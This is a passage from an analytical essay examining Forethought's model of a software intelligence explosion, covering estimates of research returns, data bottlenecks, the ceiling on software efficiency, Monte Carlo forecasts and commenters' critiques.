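The weak point of these experiments is the extrapolation from their largest models, which had about 29 million parameters, to the 2023 frontier, which used some five orders of magnitude more compute. Epoch AI's newsletter piece on software progress calls this extrapolation heroic and notes that the work leaves out gains made after the main training run. The experiments also give little direct evidence on data. Capabilities improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, and better data explains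 this more easily than scale does.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of the same figures to estimate that efficiency would have doubled every 13 months from 2017 to 2025, instead of every 7, if training runs had been held at 10^18 FLOP. Almost all of the progress at that fixed scale comes from the transformer.

Halving the measured rate of progress halves r, and Davidson wrote in September 2026 that a correction of this size "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". The median r of 1.2 already includes a multiplier of 0.56 that Davidson and Houlden applied for a fixed scale of hardware, so it doesn't need to be halved again. The newer evidence suggests that their cut was about the right size.

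By late November, Davidson thought the effect was probably small for a different reason. How much scale inflates r depends on how often someone measures progress. In his invented example, a company trains its 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and its 2026 model with three times as much. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the company records an efficiency gain of 3.3 times. The relevant gain for an explosion on fixed chips comes from training a model with the 2026 algorithms on only 10^25 FLOP. The 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, a gain of 2.5 times.

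Measured in doublings, the usual method overstates progress by about a third here. If the company compares its algorithms every few months, the error shrinks because compute grows much less between measurements. Older inventions also stop affecting the comparison, because both sets of algorithms already include them.

This answer works well for measurements that companies make internally, but less well for public estimates of r, some of which depend on models from many different years. Davidson asks AI companies to publish their internal measurements. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), he and his colleague James Tillman also discuss the case for making such data public.

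More frequent measurement doesn't help with discovery. If an idea looks useless in small runs, researchers on a fixed budget may never find out that it works. A University of Chicago group reviewed past advances and reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest ones needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. The newsletter piece adds that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time.

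Scale dependence could also make an explosion more likely. Forethought's notes suggest that each level of compute opens a new pool of possible algorithms. Compute might stop growing just after a company had reached a scale that people had barely explored, leaving many easy discoveries for the AI researchers. Past progress would then be a poor guide in either direction. This is possible but speculative, because it depends on algorithms nobody has found, whereas the transformer's growing advantage has been measured over at least part of the range.

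After writing the newsletter piece, Anson Ho thought a software explosion was less likely than he had before. He still puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15%. This is within the 10 to 40% that Davidson gave in April 2025 for nearly the same event, so the sceptic and the proponent are closer on this question than one would expect from their arguments.

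### Running out of human data

A commenter on the August paper objected to Forethought counting training data as software. The commenter argued that much recent progress came from using up an existing stock of data, such as the internet and most published books, and that more AI researchers couldn't find another internet. Davidson agreed that failing to think carefully about data was one of the biggest weaknesses of the model, and of most thinking about an intelligence explosion. He said AI systems would have to produce data themselves, for example by building virtual environments to practise in. He added that they probably wouldn't have anything as easy to use as the internet, but that the internet is badly suited to teaching real tasks and abundant labour could design much better training material. The commenter said Davidson's concession about data greatly limited how much the model changed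 their mind.

Davidson gave his full answer in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), which separates the quantity of data from its quality and its coverage (the range of skills and knowledge in the data). He isn't worried about quantity, because software progress means getting the same ability from less compute and less data, and because researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

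Improving the quality of data is harder. AI companies have done so by filtering out bad text, paying experts for demonstrations and building practice tasks from existing software, all of which draw on what people already know or have made. Once AI systems are better than the best people, they have to create better examples than people can provide, by thinking for longer or by setting problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. GovAI notes that models already learn this way in mathematics and coding, and that AI research offers similarly quick feedback because an agent can test whether a change helped. Feedback is slower and more expensive in fields such as biology.

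The coverage problem is that AI systems may have too little training data about the methods they invent. Davidson expects the first AI systems that match human researchers to learn less efficiently than people do, and to compensate with an enormous amount of human writing about current methods. When they invent a replacement for the transformer, no textbooks, forum answers or code for it will exist, so they may be worse at using it than at using the transformer. A few AI-written papers won't fix this if the next system needs millions of varied examples to learn an idea well. Davidson calls this disadvantage a "paradigm tax", and thinks AI companies could make up for it with better synthetic data and learning methods that need fewer examples.

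Davidson argues in Forethought's piece that neither data problem stops progress from accelerating. If making data above the human level adds 50% to the work for every step, each step takes longer, but a step that would have been faster than the one before still is. In the equations, the extra work slows progress but doesn't change r. He would be surprised if the data problems made an intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

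He describes these slowdowns as fairly minor, but a twofold slowdown matters for a one-year forecast. It has the same effect as halving the initial speed-up from 8 to 4, which reduces the progress made in the median run's first year from 4.4 years' worth to 2.5.

The handicap might not be constant, either. Past estimates of r count every gain from better data as a return to research, even gains from copying human expertise. Epoch AI's newsletter piece suggests that better data may account for most software progress. If half the past doublings came from human knowledge, and AI systems couldn't replace that source at a similar rate, r itself would fall by about half. Davidson's best evidence against this is that data in many areas has been approaching the level of top experts for some time, plausibly without a slowdown in software progress.

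The data and scale objections partly offset each other. If more of past progress came from better data, less of it came from scaling up a few algorithms, so it matters less that training runs would stop growing. Epoch AI's piece leaves open the possibility that a company might sustain an explosion mainly by building better practice environments. The company would then depend heavily on its AI systems' ability to make training data better than anything people have produced.

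## How far software could improve before it hits a ceiling

Shortages of compute and data affect how fast software improves, but fixed compute also limits how far it can improve. No algorithm could make a pocket calculator perform as well as a top human expert. Davidson and Houlden call this ceiling the effective limits of software, and estimate that it lies 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of training efficiency beyond ASARA.

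The distance from current software to the ceiling is 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent growth rate of effective compute, or 12 to 32 years of software progress alone at its old pace. The simulation treats every distance in the range as equally likely, so the median is 11 years of AI progress. In the simulation, r falls steadily as software approaches the ceiling.

Davidson and Houlden use the human brain as an intermediate reference point. They estimate how much less efficiently ASARA learns than a person, and then how far learning efficiency could rise above the human level.

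### From ASARA to the brain

Davidson and Houlden assume that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a person's learning up to that age takes about 10^24 operations. They assume that a company trains ASARA with 10^28 operations, a tenth of what Epoch AI thinks the largest developer could manage by the end of the decade. If ASARA and the person end up as equally good researchers, ASARA needed 10,000 times as much computation as the person did.

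This comparison also assumes that ASARA, once trained, does as much research per operation as a human brain. That assumption roughly matches the definition of ASARA. Chips that perform 10^21 operations a second could finish the training run in about four months and then run the equivalent of a million human brains. For a company with 1,000 researchers, that is 1,000 brains per researcher, compared with 900 in the definition.

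Forethought estimates that training ASARA will take between two and six orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain uses to learn. The range is wide because nobody knows how much computation the brain does or how much ASARA's training will take. The gap would be only two orders of magnitude if, for example, the brain performs 10^17 operations a second, or if better algorithms let a company train ASARA with 10^26 operations. Software progress before ASARA therefore uses up some of the room for improvement that would otherwise be left for the explosion.

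This half of the estimate is better grounded, because brains do learn this efficiently. But software may not be able to match them on the chips a company already owns. Evolution developed the brain's hardware and its learning algorithm together, while AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have to work around their limits, such as how fast the chips can read from memory.

### Seven ways to improve on the brain

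For the distance beyond the brain, Davidson and Houlden list seven possible sources of improvement and guess a range for each.

| Source of improvement | Estimated gain | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| More data | 10 to 100,000 times | 1 to 5 |
| More relevant data | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better data | 3 to 300 times | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times | 0.5 to 2 |
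| Going beyond the variation between people | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Better coordination | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| **Total** | | **4 to 14** |

The estimated gain from more data is the largest and most doubtful item, and it rests on a scaling rule for language models. The case for more relevant data is simpler. A machine learning expert spends at most eight hours a day on focused learning, while an AI system could spend 24, which alone gives a factor of 3. People also spend much of their study time on subjects that don't help with AI research, such as poetry and history.

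As for quality, people learn much faster from an outstanding teacher with carefully prepared material. AI systems could prepare even better material, including demonstrations of work no person could do. The upper end of 300 depends on AI systems getting very good at making their own training data, which Davidson has since described as one of the harder problems for the loop.

The physical constraints come from the brain being a living organ. Signals travel through it slowly. Transformers depend on reusing the same connection strengths in different places, which the brain can't do. Each synapse adjusts only to what happens near it, while the usual method of training AI updates a whole network at once.

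Differences in intelligence between people suggest that software could improve further. Davidson and Houlden think that combining the best existing mutations, and making more changes of the same kind, might raise human intelligence by over 100 IQ points. They roughly calculate that doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning would add about 30 points, so a 100-point gain would be equivalent to 10 times as much computation.

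Evolution is also a blind search that leaves obvious flaws in place. For example, one of the giraffe's nerves runs down the neck and back up, ending close to where it started. The brain's learning algorithm has to fit in the genome, which holds at most about 10^9 bits. AI systems could write far more complicated algorithms, or build some knowledge directly into a model so that it doesn't have to learn it. Copies of an AI might also coordinate better than people do, by sharing internal states instead of putting everything into words.

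The lower ends of the seven ranges add up to 4 orders of magnitude and the upper ends to 14. The first version of the paper gave the upper total as 12, which Davidson corrected after Lukas Finnveden pointed out the error in the online discussion. Davidson and Houlden still use 10 as the upper bound because, they say, the high end "seems extremely high" and some gains may appear under more than one heading. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude for the gap between ASARA and the brain gives the final range of 6 to 16.

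The upper bound of 10 is therefore a judgement, and it stayed the same after a hundredfold correction to the underlying sum. This bound also lowers the central estimate from 9, the sum of the midpoints of the seven ranges, to 7, the midpoint of 4 to 10. If the seven gains were independent, and every value within each range were equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the total would exceed 10 about a quarter of the time.

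Some reduction seems right, because items on the list overlap. Studying relevant material all day is partly a way of getting more data. Better coordination makes a team more capable but doesn't make its members learn more efficiently, so it arguably belongs in a different calculation.

Adding these gains to the gap below the brain raises another problem. Current AI systems already reuse weights, update whole networks at once, and train on far more data for their size than a brain does, yet in Davidson and Houlden's example, ASARA learns 10,000 times less efficiently than a person. The full range assumes that a future system could combine whatever makes the brain so efficient with the advantages AI already has, but nobody knows whether the two are compatible.

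The lower end also deserves some doubt. It assumes that every item on the list contributes at least a factor of 3, which leaves out the possibility that some of these ideas don't work at all.

### Whether the brain has too little data

The largest item comes from DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" paper. It examined how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between a larger model and more data, and found that the two should grow together as compute increases. The usual rule of thumb is about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter (an adjustable number that the model learns).

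Davidson and Houlden apply this rule to the brain by counting its roughly 10^14 synapses as parameters and assuming that it takes in one data point a second, or 10^9 over 30 years. By this standard the brain is far too large for its data, because it gets only one data point for every 100,000 synapses, about two million times less than the recommended ratio.

They then ask how much compute it would take to train a model to the same performance if its size and data were in balance. A rough estimate read off a chart was a saving of more than five orders of magnitude. Tamay Besiroglu, who also worked on the early estimates of r, wrote code to calculate it properly and got 4.5 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden give a range of 10 to 100,000 times, since the best balance for a brain might be completely different from that for a language model. They still find it very plausible that the brain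 has too little data, because no animal lives long enough to learn for thousands of years.

The rule also implies that a balanced brain would have 20 data points per synapse. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, so for the same computation, this brain would have about 1,400 times fewer synapses and 1,400 times as much experience. At one data point a second, it would have to learn for more than 40,000 years.

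In a podcast episode that Forethought released in November 2026, James Tillman doubted the estimate based on this rule. The ideal brain in that discussion is even stranger, because it is the size of a honeybee's and learns for a million years. It is hard to believe that such a small brain would outperform a human one, however long it learned. DeepMind derived the rule from language models whose size and data were much closer to balance, and the human brain is far outside that range.

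Taken literally, the saving of 4.5 orders of magnitude means about 3 × 10^19 operations would be enough to match a human lifetime of learning. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 times as much to train GPT-3. A model that used the brain's learning algorithm might need that much less, but if the algorithm is so much better than GPT-3's, there is little reason to expect it to follow the same rule about size and data.

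Dropping this item would lower the midpoint of the final range only from 11 to 10 orders of magnitude. The other six items add up to between 3 and 9 orders of magnitude, and including the gap below the brain gives 5 to 15. Davidson and Houlden had already removed four orders of magnitude from the upper end of their total, almost as much as the Chinchilla argument adds there.

### More ability or less compute

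Better software can produce a more capable system with the same compute, or an equally capable system with less. Davidson and Houlden call these the upward and downward directions, and their range applies to the upward one. At the top of the range, a training run of 10^28 operations would produce a system as capable as one that ASARA's algorithms would have needed 10^44 operations to train.

The downward limit must be much closer. Cutting training compute by sixteen orders of magnitude would mean training ASARA with 10^12 operations, which Davidson and Houlden estimate the brain performs in a thousandth of a second. They also say that nobody could train a human-level AI with the compute GPT-4 uses for a single pass through its network.

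This distinction weakens one argument for a low ceiling. The paper notes that gains of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude would be far larger than any on record. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell a hundredfold in three years, and it wasn't confident in any much larger gains. Even the 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023 that Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain is only 4.3 orders of magnitude.

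But Epoch AI measured how little compute developers needed to reach a fixed level of performance, which is downward progress. Finnveden pointed this out in the discussion of Davidson and Houlden's paper, and Davidson agreed that it weakened the case against a high upper bound. He knew of no data on upward progress but suggested a way to collect some. Researchers could train the best model they can today with the compute used for GPT-2 or GPT-3, then estimate from older scaling trends how much compute a model that good would have needed at the time.

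The same distinction is a problem for the Chinchilla calculation. It measures how much less compute would be needed to match the brain, but Davidson and Houlden add the result to a total meant to measure how much more ability the same compute could produce. The two gains may differ in size.

Finnveden also questioned whether 14 orders of magnitude was so extreme as a limit on how far any technology could improve. As an example, Finnveden cited the cost of transistors, which fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005, but admitted that this was somewhat cherry-picked. Davidson liked the comparison but noted that early transistors were much worse than anything evolution had produced, while the ceiling estimate starts from the brain.

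He therefore tried a comparison that also starts from the brain. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second on 20 watts gets about 5 × 10^13 operations per joule, slightly more than current chips. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, would allow roughly 3 × 10^19. That is nearly six orders of magnitude above the brain, and reversible computing, an unusual design, could go further. The figure falls within the paper's range of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, but it concerns the energy efficiency of hardware. It shows that evolution can stop far short of a physical limit, which is only loose evidence about learning algorithms.

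### The dispute over false precision

One commenter on Davidson and Houlden's paper objected to the whole method behind these numbers, calling the model "far more detailed than its inputs are known". The commenter asked why a better learning algorithm should give a gain of 3 to 30 times, and not 300 or 3 million, when the known laws of physics barely limit the answer. The commenter raised the same objection to the 300-fold upper estimate for better data. After reading the paper carefully twice, the commenter found no argument for placing the limit 4 to 10 orders of magnitude above the brain.

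Davidson replied that the commenter had picked out exactly the right item. He said the entry for better learning algorithms was in effect a category for all other possible improvements, and was "especially ungrounded". He had included it because a reviewer pointed out that the list might be missing fundamental improvements, and leaving them out would have biased the estimate downwards. He got the numbers by asking various people how learning could become more efficient than the brain's and to guess the size of each gain. Others then reviewed the results. He accepted that the simulation greatly understated the uncertainty, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. He thought a week of research and expert interviews could improve the estimate substantially.

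The commenter was more worried that a 40-page paper with a growth model and a Monte Carlo simulation looks like strong evidence, and that people who don't read it closely might make important decisions based on a forecast that rests largely on guesses. Another commenter added that a calculation can be no more accurate than its least accurate input. This commenter thought the distance to the ceiling decides whether AI gets only somewhat better at software engineering or becomes almost godlike, so any estimate of that distance comes close to assuming the answer.

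Davidson thought parts of this were unfair. The model is four lines of code, and writing it down lets other people replace his inputs with their own. The paper also says that readers shouldn't trust the exact numbers. An earlier draft contained more warnings, but reviewers called them excessive. He took the criticism as a sign that he should have ignored the reviewers.

He did change the paper. He had said it forecast "exactly" how big an explosion would be, but only to contrast it with the paper he wrote with Eth. He agreed that readers could think he was claiming precision, and removed the word. He also added a warning near the top that guesswork had significantly influenced the results, another that the distance to the ceiling was a "massive remaining uncertainty", and a note that some of the gains could plausibly exceed their upper estimates.

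He rejected the claim that the paper contained no evidence about the size of an explosion, and listed five pieces:

- r may already be below 1 when ASARA arrives, in which case the explosion would be short.
- Ten years of progress means about ten orders of magnitude of efficiency gains. Many technologies have never improved that much in their whole history, and r could easily fall below 1 along the way.
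- The gap between ASARA and human learning could have turned out much larger or much smaller.
- Readers can see roughly where some of the estimated gains beyond the brain come from, such as those based on its lack of data or on the differences between people.
- The experts he asked could have failed to think of any large improvements beyond the brain, but they thought of several.

This is a fair defence of the forecast, but it only partly answers the objection about the ceiling. The evidence on r, and on how far other technologies have improved, concerns whether software would get anywhere near the ceiling. The gap between ASARA and the brain covers only the lower part of the distance to it. Only the list of gains beyond the brain covers the rest, and it gives reasons to expect substantial room for improvement but no reason to rule out far more. Davidson conceded much of this, writing that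 someone who already believed one of the gains was enormous wouldn't find much in the paper to change their mind.

### What a higher ceiling does to the forecast

Because of Finnveden's correction, Davidson reran the simulation with an upper bound of 16 orders of magnitude above the brain instead of 10. He took the corrected total of 14 and added 2 in case some of the ranges were too low. Including the gap below the brain, the highest possible ceiling would rise from 16 to 22 years of progress.

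The chance of more than three years of progress within one year hardly changed. The chance of more than ten years rose from about 15% to about 25%, and the chance of more than 15 years of progress in under four months rose from almost zero to about 10%. Davidson thought 16 was a reasonable upper bound for someone else to use, but it seemed too high to him, and he left the published results unchanged.

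The table below shows what happens when the model's four lines of code are run with different ceilings, and why the two forecasts respond so differently. Each run uses an initial speed-up of 8 and a p of 0.3, as in the median run. The lowest ceiling, four years, is roughly what would remain if nothing could learn more efficiently than a brain.

| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress | Progress in the first year if r starts at 1.2 | Progress in the first year if r starts at 3.6 |
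|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8 years | 4 years |
| 6 | 3.4 years | 6 years |
| 11 | 4.4 years | 11 years |
| 16 | 5.2 years | 15.9 years |
| 22 | 5.9 years | 21.7 years |

With r at its median of 1.2, progress slows long before software reaches the ceiling. Doubling the distance to the ceiling, from 11 to 22 years of progress, adds only a year and a half to the progress made, and even the lowest ceiling in the paper's range allows more than three years of progress. With r at 3.6, the top of its range, software gets all or nearly all of the way to the ceiling within the year, so the ceiling alone determines the size of the explosion.

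Software can't make ten years of progress unless the ceiling is at least that far away. It is in 60% of the simulated cases under the published range of 6 to 16 years, and in 75% if the range extends to 22. In all of the added cases, r also falls more slowly because the ceiling is further off. Guesses about how far software could improve beyond the brain's level therefore matter little for the forecast of three years of progress in one year, but a great deal for the forecast of ten.

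## The simulated forecasts and what drives them

Davidson and Houlden give each of the model's four inputs a range of possible values and run a Monte Carlo simulation. For each run, the computer picks a random value for each input, runs the model's four lines of code, and calculates how much progress results in any one year or any four months. The probability of an outcome is the share of runs in which it occurs.

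| Input | Lowest | Median | Highest | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 | 8 | 32 | Log-uniform |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Log-uniform |
| Parallel-labour parameter (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Log-uniform |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress | 6 | 11 | 16 | Uniform |

The range assumed for r sets the chance that progress accelerates, before any simulation is run. The whole range covers a factor of 9, and the part above 1, where progress accelerates, covers a factor of 3.6. On a logarithmic scale, that part makes up ln 3.6 / ln 9 = 1.28 / 2.20, or 58% of the range. The paper's statement that progress will probably accelerate is therefore an assumption of the simulation rather than a result.

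The simulation gives these results:

| Outcome | Share of runs | Average pace of software progress needed (2020–2024 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress within one year | 57% | 6 |
| At least 3 years within four months | 41% | 18 |
| At least 10 years within one year | 18% | 20 |
| At least 10 years within four months | 12% | 60 |

The paces in the last column are high because, with compute fixed, three years' worth of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress. Davidson and Houlden warn against taking more than one significant figure seriously, and rounding to one figure gives the 60% and 20% in their summary.

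The runs mostly fall into two groups. In 43% of them, no single year contains three years of progress, and in 41%, three years of progress fit into four months. The median run takes about seven months, which puts it among the 16% in between. It is a poor guide to a typical outcome, because an explosion in this model usually either fades early or becomes much faster.

Davidson and Houlden trust a verbal summary more than the percentages. They say that AI progress, averaged over a year, could easily be more than 3 times faster than it has been and potentially more than 10 times faster, but won't be 30 times faster without a major paradigm shift. The 30-times limit follows directly from their inputs, because the highest ceiling in the simulation is 16 years of progress away, so no run could produce 30 years of progress.

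### Why three years is a little more likely than not

In the online discussion of Davidson and Houlden's paper, Lukas Finnveden worked out where the two main forecasts come from, and Davidson agreed. If r stayed at 1, the pace of progress would stay constant after the initial jump, so making three years of progress in one year would require an initial speed-up above 6. About 60% of the speed-ups in the simulation are that high.

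When r isn't 1, the pace changes with every doubling of software, and three years of progress takes 24 doublings. Finnveden concluded that r matters somewhat more than the speed-up. Three years of progress in a year is very likely if r is well above 1 and very unlikely if r is well below 1. When r is close to 1, the speed-up can decide the outcome.

Running the model with p and the ceiling at their medians shows how close to 1 r has to be:

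| r at the start | Initial speed-up needed for 3 years of progress in one year | Chance of a speed-up that high |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 36 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 18 | 21% |
| 0.9 | 11 | 39% |
| 1.0 | 7.8 | 51% |
| 1.2 | 4.8 | 68% |
| 1.35 | 3.2 | 83% |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 100% |

In about 40% of runs, r starts above 1.5, and even the lowest speed-up in the range is enough to produce three years of progress. In about 26%, r starts so far below 1 that even the highest speed-up isn't enough. In the remaining third, the outcome depends on the speed-up. Averaging over the whole range of r gives a 58% chance of three years of progress, close to the published 57%.

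The table gives a required speed-up of 7.8 when r starts at 1, instead of Finnveden's 6, because r begins to fall immediately. Finnveden estimated that this lowers the chance of three years of progress by only 5 to 10%, because the ceiling is usually much further away than three years.

The chance of making three years of progress in a year is almost the same as the chance that r starts above 1, but this is partly a coincidence. With p and the ceiling at their medians, about 4% of all runs make three years of progress in a year although r starts below 1, because they have a large initial speed-up. These runs nearly offset the roughly 5% that fall short although r starts above 1.

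The forecast depends heavily on the median of r, which Davidson and Houlden reached through a series of rough adjustments. With a median of 1.0 and an equally wide range, the chance of three years of progress in one year falls to about 49%. With a median of 0.7, which follows from the lower estimate of what greater capability is worth, it falls to about a third. Someone who accepts the model but disagrees with one of those adjustments could reasonably think such rapid progress is unlikely.

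The value of p also matters when r is below 1, because a lower p makes progress slow down more gently. If r starts at 0.8, the required speed-up is about 10 with p at 0.15 and 18 with p at 0.3. With p at 0.6, no speed-up in the range is high enough.

### Why ten years takes more luck

Ten years of progress within a year requires both a high r and a distant ceiling. Finnveden tested this by changing one assumption at a time. With no ceiling, the chance of that much progress was about 60%, roughly the chance that r is above 1. With r set to 3.6, the top of its range, the chance was again about 60%, roughly the chance that the ceiling is more than ten years away.

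If those were the only two requirements, the chance of meeting both would be about 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. Finnveden got 33% by keeping r constant until software reached the ceiling. The published figure is only 18% because r falls throughout the run in the actual model, and progress becomes very slow near the ceiling.

Finnveden roughly allowed for this by requiring some margin on both inputs. The ceiling might have to be at least 11 years away, because the last year of progress before it would be slow, and r might have to start above 1.5, so that progress has time to gain speed before r drops below 1. The first requirement is met in 50% of the simulation's runs and the second in 40%, and multiplying these gives 20%.

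The margin needed on r depends on the ceiling. With the initial speed-up at 8 and p at 0.3, the model gives approximately these values:

| Distance to the ceiling | r needed for 10 years of progress in one year | Chance of an r that high |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 years | Impossible | 0% |
| 10 years | 3.4 | 3% |
| 11 years | 2.2 | 22% |
| 13 years | 1.7 | 33% |
| 16 years | 1.5 | 39% |

A ceiling just above ten years of progress is of little use because the last doublings take so long. With a ceiling at 11 years of progress and r starting at 2.2, software needs 80 doublings to make ten years of progress, and the last ten take almost two thirds of the year.

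The initial speed-up matters less here than for the three-year forecast, because even a modest acceleration can make up for a slow start over 80 doublings. Finnveden found that changing the initial speed-up moved the probability up or down by 5 to 10%.

The ten-year forecast is less reliable than the three-year one. It depends on guesses about how far software could improve beyond the brain, and it rose to about 25% when Davidson reran the simulation with a higher ceiling. It also depends on the rule that r falls in a straight line, which lowers the probability from 33% to 18%, and nobody has evidence for that particular rule. If the median r were 0.7, the probability would be about 5%.

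### Drawing r and p separately

Davidson and Houlden discuss a possible objection to drawing random values of r and p independently. Since r equals p/β, where β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, the simulation could instead draw p and β, which are more fundamental, and calculate r from them.

The choice changes which combinations of p, β and r occur. If β stays at 0.25, doubling p from 0.3 to 0.6 also doubles r, from 1.2 to 2.4. In the published simulation, p doesn't affect r, so doubling p doubles β instead.

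Davidson and Houlden defend this because their best evidence is about r, which they can estimate without knowing p or β. Suppose this evidence shows that r is 2. Then β must be 0.15 if p is 0.3, and 0.3 if p is 0.6. A higher p is therefore a reason to think that improvements get harder to find more quickly, because otherwise the historical data would have shown a higher r. They call the model a "glorified BOTEC" (back-of-the-envelope calculation) and doubt that a more sophisticated method would change the main result.

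This is a good answer for the historical data, but r also includes an adjustment for fixed compute, and the right size of that adjustment depends on α, the weight of labour relative to compute. If α is low, p is low too, and r should fall a lot once compute stops growing. The initial speed-up also depends on α.

The three inputs should therefore tend to be high together or low together. Drawing them independently makes these combinations too rare. Correcting this would probably change the three-year forecast very little, because r alone determines the outcome of about two thirds of the runs. It would probably raise the ten-year forecast, because runs with a high r would more often have a high speed-up and p too.

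A larger problem is that the simulation holds some of its assumptions fixed. Every run treats labour and compute as fairly easy to substitute for each other (an elasticity of 1), lowers r in a straight line, and attributes half of past progress to software. For example, with r constant at 1, achieving three years of progress in one year would require a speed-up of 4.5 if software had supplied two thirds of past progress, and 9 if it had supplied one third. The true uncertainty is therefore wider than the spread of the simulated results.

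### Making time to retrain

Davidson and Houlden also tested two more realistic versions of the model. One includes the time it takes to train new AI systems, and in the other, AI approaches full automation gradually.

| Outcome | Standard model | With retraining | With a gradual approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years within one year | 56% | 57% | 59% |
| At least 3 years within four months | 41% | 41% | 48% |
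| At least 10 years within one year | 17% | 19% | 32% |
| At least 10 years within four months | 12% | 14% | 24% |

Two of the figures for the standard model are one percentage point lower than in the main results, probably because the computer drew new random values.

In the retraining version, developers must train a new system before they can benefit from better software. As progress speeds up, they use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training, as Eth and Davidson suggested.

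Davidson and Houlden assume that training time must halve whenever the pace of progress doubles, and that halving it uses up one doubling of software. If the pace would otherwise double after every N software doublings, it therefore doubles after every N + 1, such as six instead of five.

The same reasoning applies in reverse when progress slows down. Developers then have more time for each training run, and a longer run on the same chips produces a better system. If the pace would otherwise halve after every five software doublings, it halves after every six instead. The code divides the exponent p(1/r − 1), which determines how much longer or shorter each doubling takes than the last, by one plus its absolute value.

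Retraining barely affects the acceleration in a typical run. With the median inputs, the pace of progress would at first double once every 20 software doublings, or every 21 with retraining. The effect is much larger near the ceiling, where progress slows sharply. When r has fallen to 0.2 and p is 0.3, each doubling takes 2.3 times as long as the one before in the standard model, but only about 1.5 times as long with retraining. This is probably why retraining slightly raises the chance of ten years of progress, since those runs often end close to the ceiling.

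The retraining version covers only changes in pace after ASARA arrives. Davidson and Houlden say their estimate of the initial speed-up already allows for training time. If it didn't, an eightfold speed-up would require training to become eight times shorter, which by their rule would use up three software doublings, or less than half a year of progress.

Their rule may be too generous, though. Halving the length of a training run without making the system worse takes a doubling of training efficiency, which they count elsewhere as two doublings of software. The eightfold cut would then use up six software doublings, still less than a year of progress.

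### Approaching full automation gradually

The gradual version starts five years before full automation, with a boost from AI that grows from 10%. Davidson and Houlden attribute this growth to compute, which doubles 12 times over the five years (a roughly 4,000-fold increase) and then stops growing.

This version gives a 32% chance of ten years of progress within one year, almost twice the standard figure. A commenter found this confusing because if earlier systems find many of the easy improvements, ASARA should have less left to do and the explosion should be smaller.

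Davidson explained that the standard model already allows for the earlier systems, by using a lower r and a closer ceiling. The gradual version simulates their progress directly, so he and Houlden removed those allowances:

| Input | Standard range and median | Gradual range and median |
|---|---|---|
| r | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 | 0.57 to 5.1, median 1.7 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress | 6 to 16, median 11 | 9 to 19, median 14 |

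Removing the allowances had a bigger effect than adding the earlier systems. Davidson said the gradual version would give a slower explosion if all inputs stayed the same.

Finnveden's method shows why the new inputs change the ten-year forecast so much. They raise the chance that r starts above 1 from 58% to 74%, and the chance that the ceiling is more than ten years away from 60% to 90%. The product of the two rises from 35% to 67%, almost doubling as the simulated probability did.

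Davidson was surprised that the results were so much more aggressive, but he thinks the gradual version is probably the best of the three and suggested testing it more thoroughly. Its 32% deserves more doubt than his assessment suggests, because the published equations apply the full feedback loop from the first day. In them, doubling the software doubles all research labour, which is true only once AI does all the research. Five years before ASARA, people would still be doing most of it.

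This can make progress much too fast in the early years. Software would double 20 times in five years even at its old pace. With r at 1.7, p at 0.3 and the ceiling 14 years away, the loop alone would make progress more than four times as fast by the end of that period, on top of the boost that the model adds separately. Some of the simulated explosions may therefore begin well before AI could produce them.

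### If the supply of chips keeps growing

All of these forecasts leave out growth in compute after ASARA arrives. A commenter expected compute to keep growing two- to fourfold a year during an explosion and asked Davidson for at least a rough estimate of the effect.

Davidson cautiously estimated that growth in compute would add half a year of progress per year, as it does now. A run with four years of progress in its first year would therefore have four and a half. But more compute also speeds up software progress. If r is 0.5, each doubling of compute eventually leads to one doubling of software, so compute adds a full year of progress instead of half.

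For an r of 1 or more, Davidson considered what would happen if compute tripled. His median inputs imply that training AI researchers with three times the compute would make research about twice as fast, and running more of them might make it three times as fast. The later, slower part of the explosion would then go two to three times faster. He guessed that this would again add about a year of progress.

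The commenter was puzzled that the effect was so small, having expected ten times the compute to make progress about eight times as fast after full automation. Davidson agreed that the pace would rise almost in proportion to compute, but said this wouldn't make the explosion much bigger. A company might make ten years of progress in 6 months instead of 12. By then r would have fallen below 1 and progress would be slowing quickly, so the company might have made only about 11 years of progress by the end of the year.

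He suggested checking this by doubling the initial speed-up, which has a similar effect to doubling compute. In the median run, doubling the speed-up adds about a year and a half of progress to the first year. A real company's compute would grow during the year instead of doubling on the first day, so the gain from faster software would be smaller. Adding the half year of progress that comes directly from more compute, Davidson's estimate of about one extra year looks reasonable.

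An extra year matters more for the three-year forecast than for the ten-year one. If compute supplies one of the three years, software has to supply only two. With r constant at 1, this lowers the required speed-up from 6 to 4 and raises the chance of reaching it from 60% to 75%.

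## What the compressed years would amount to, and how other forecasts compare

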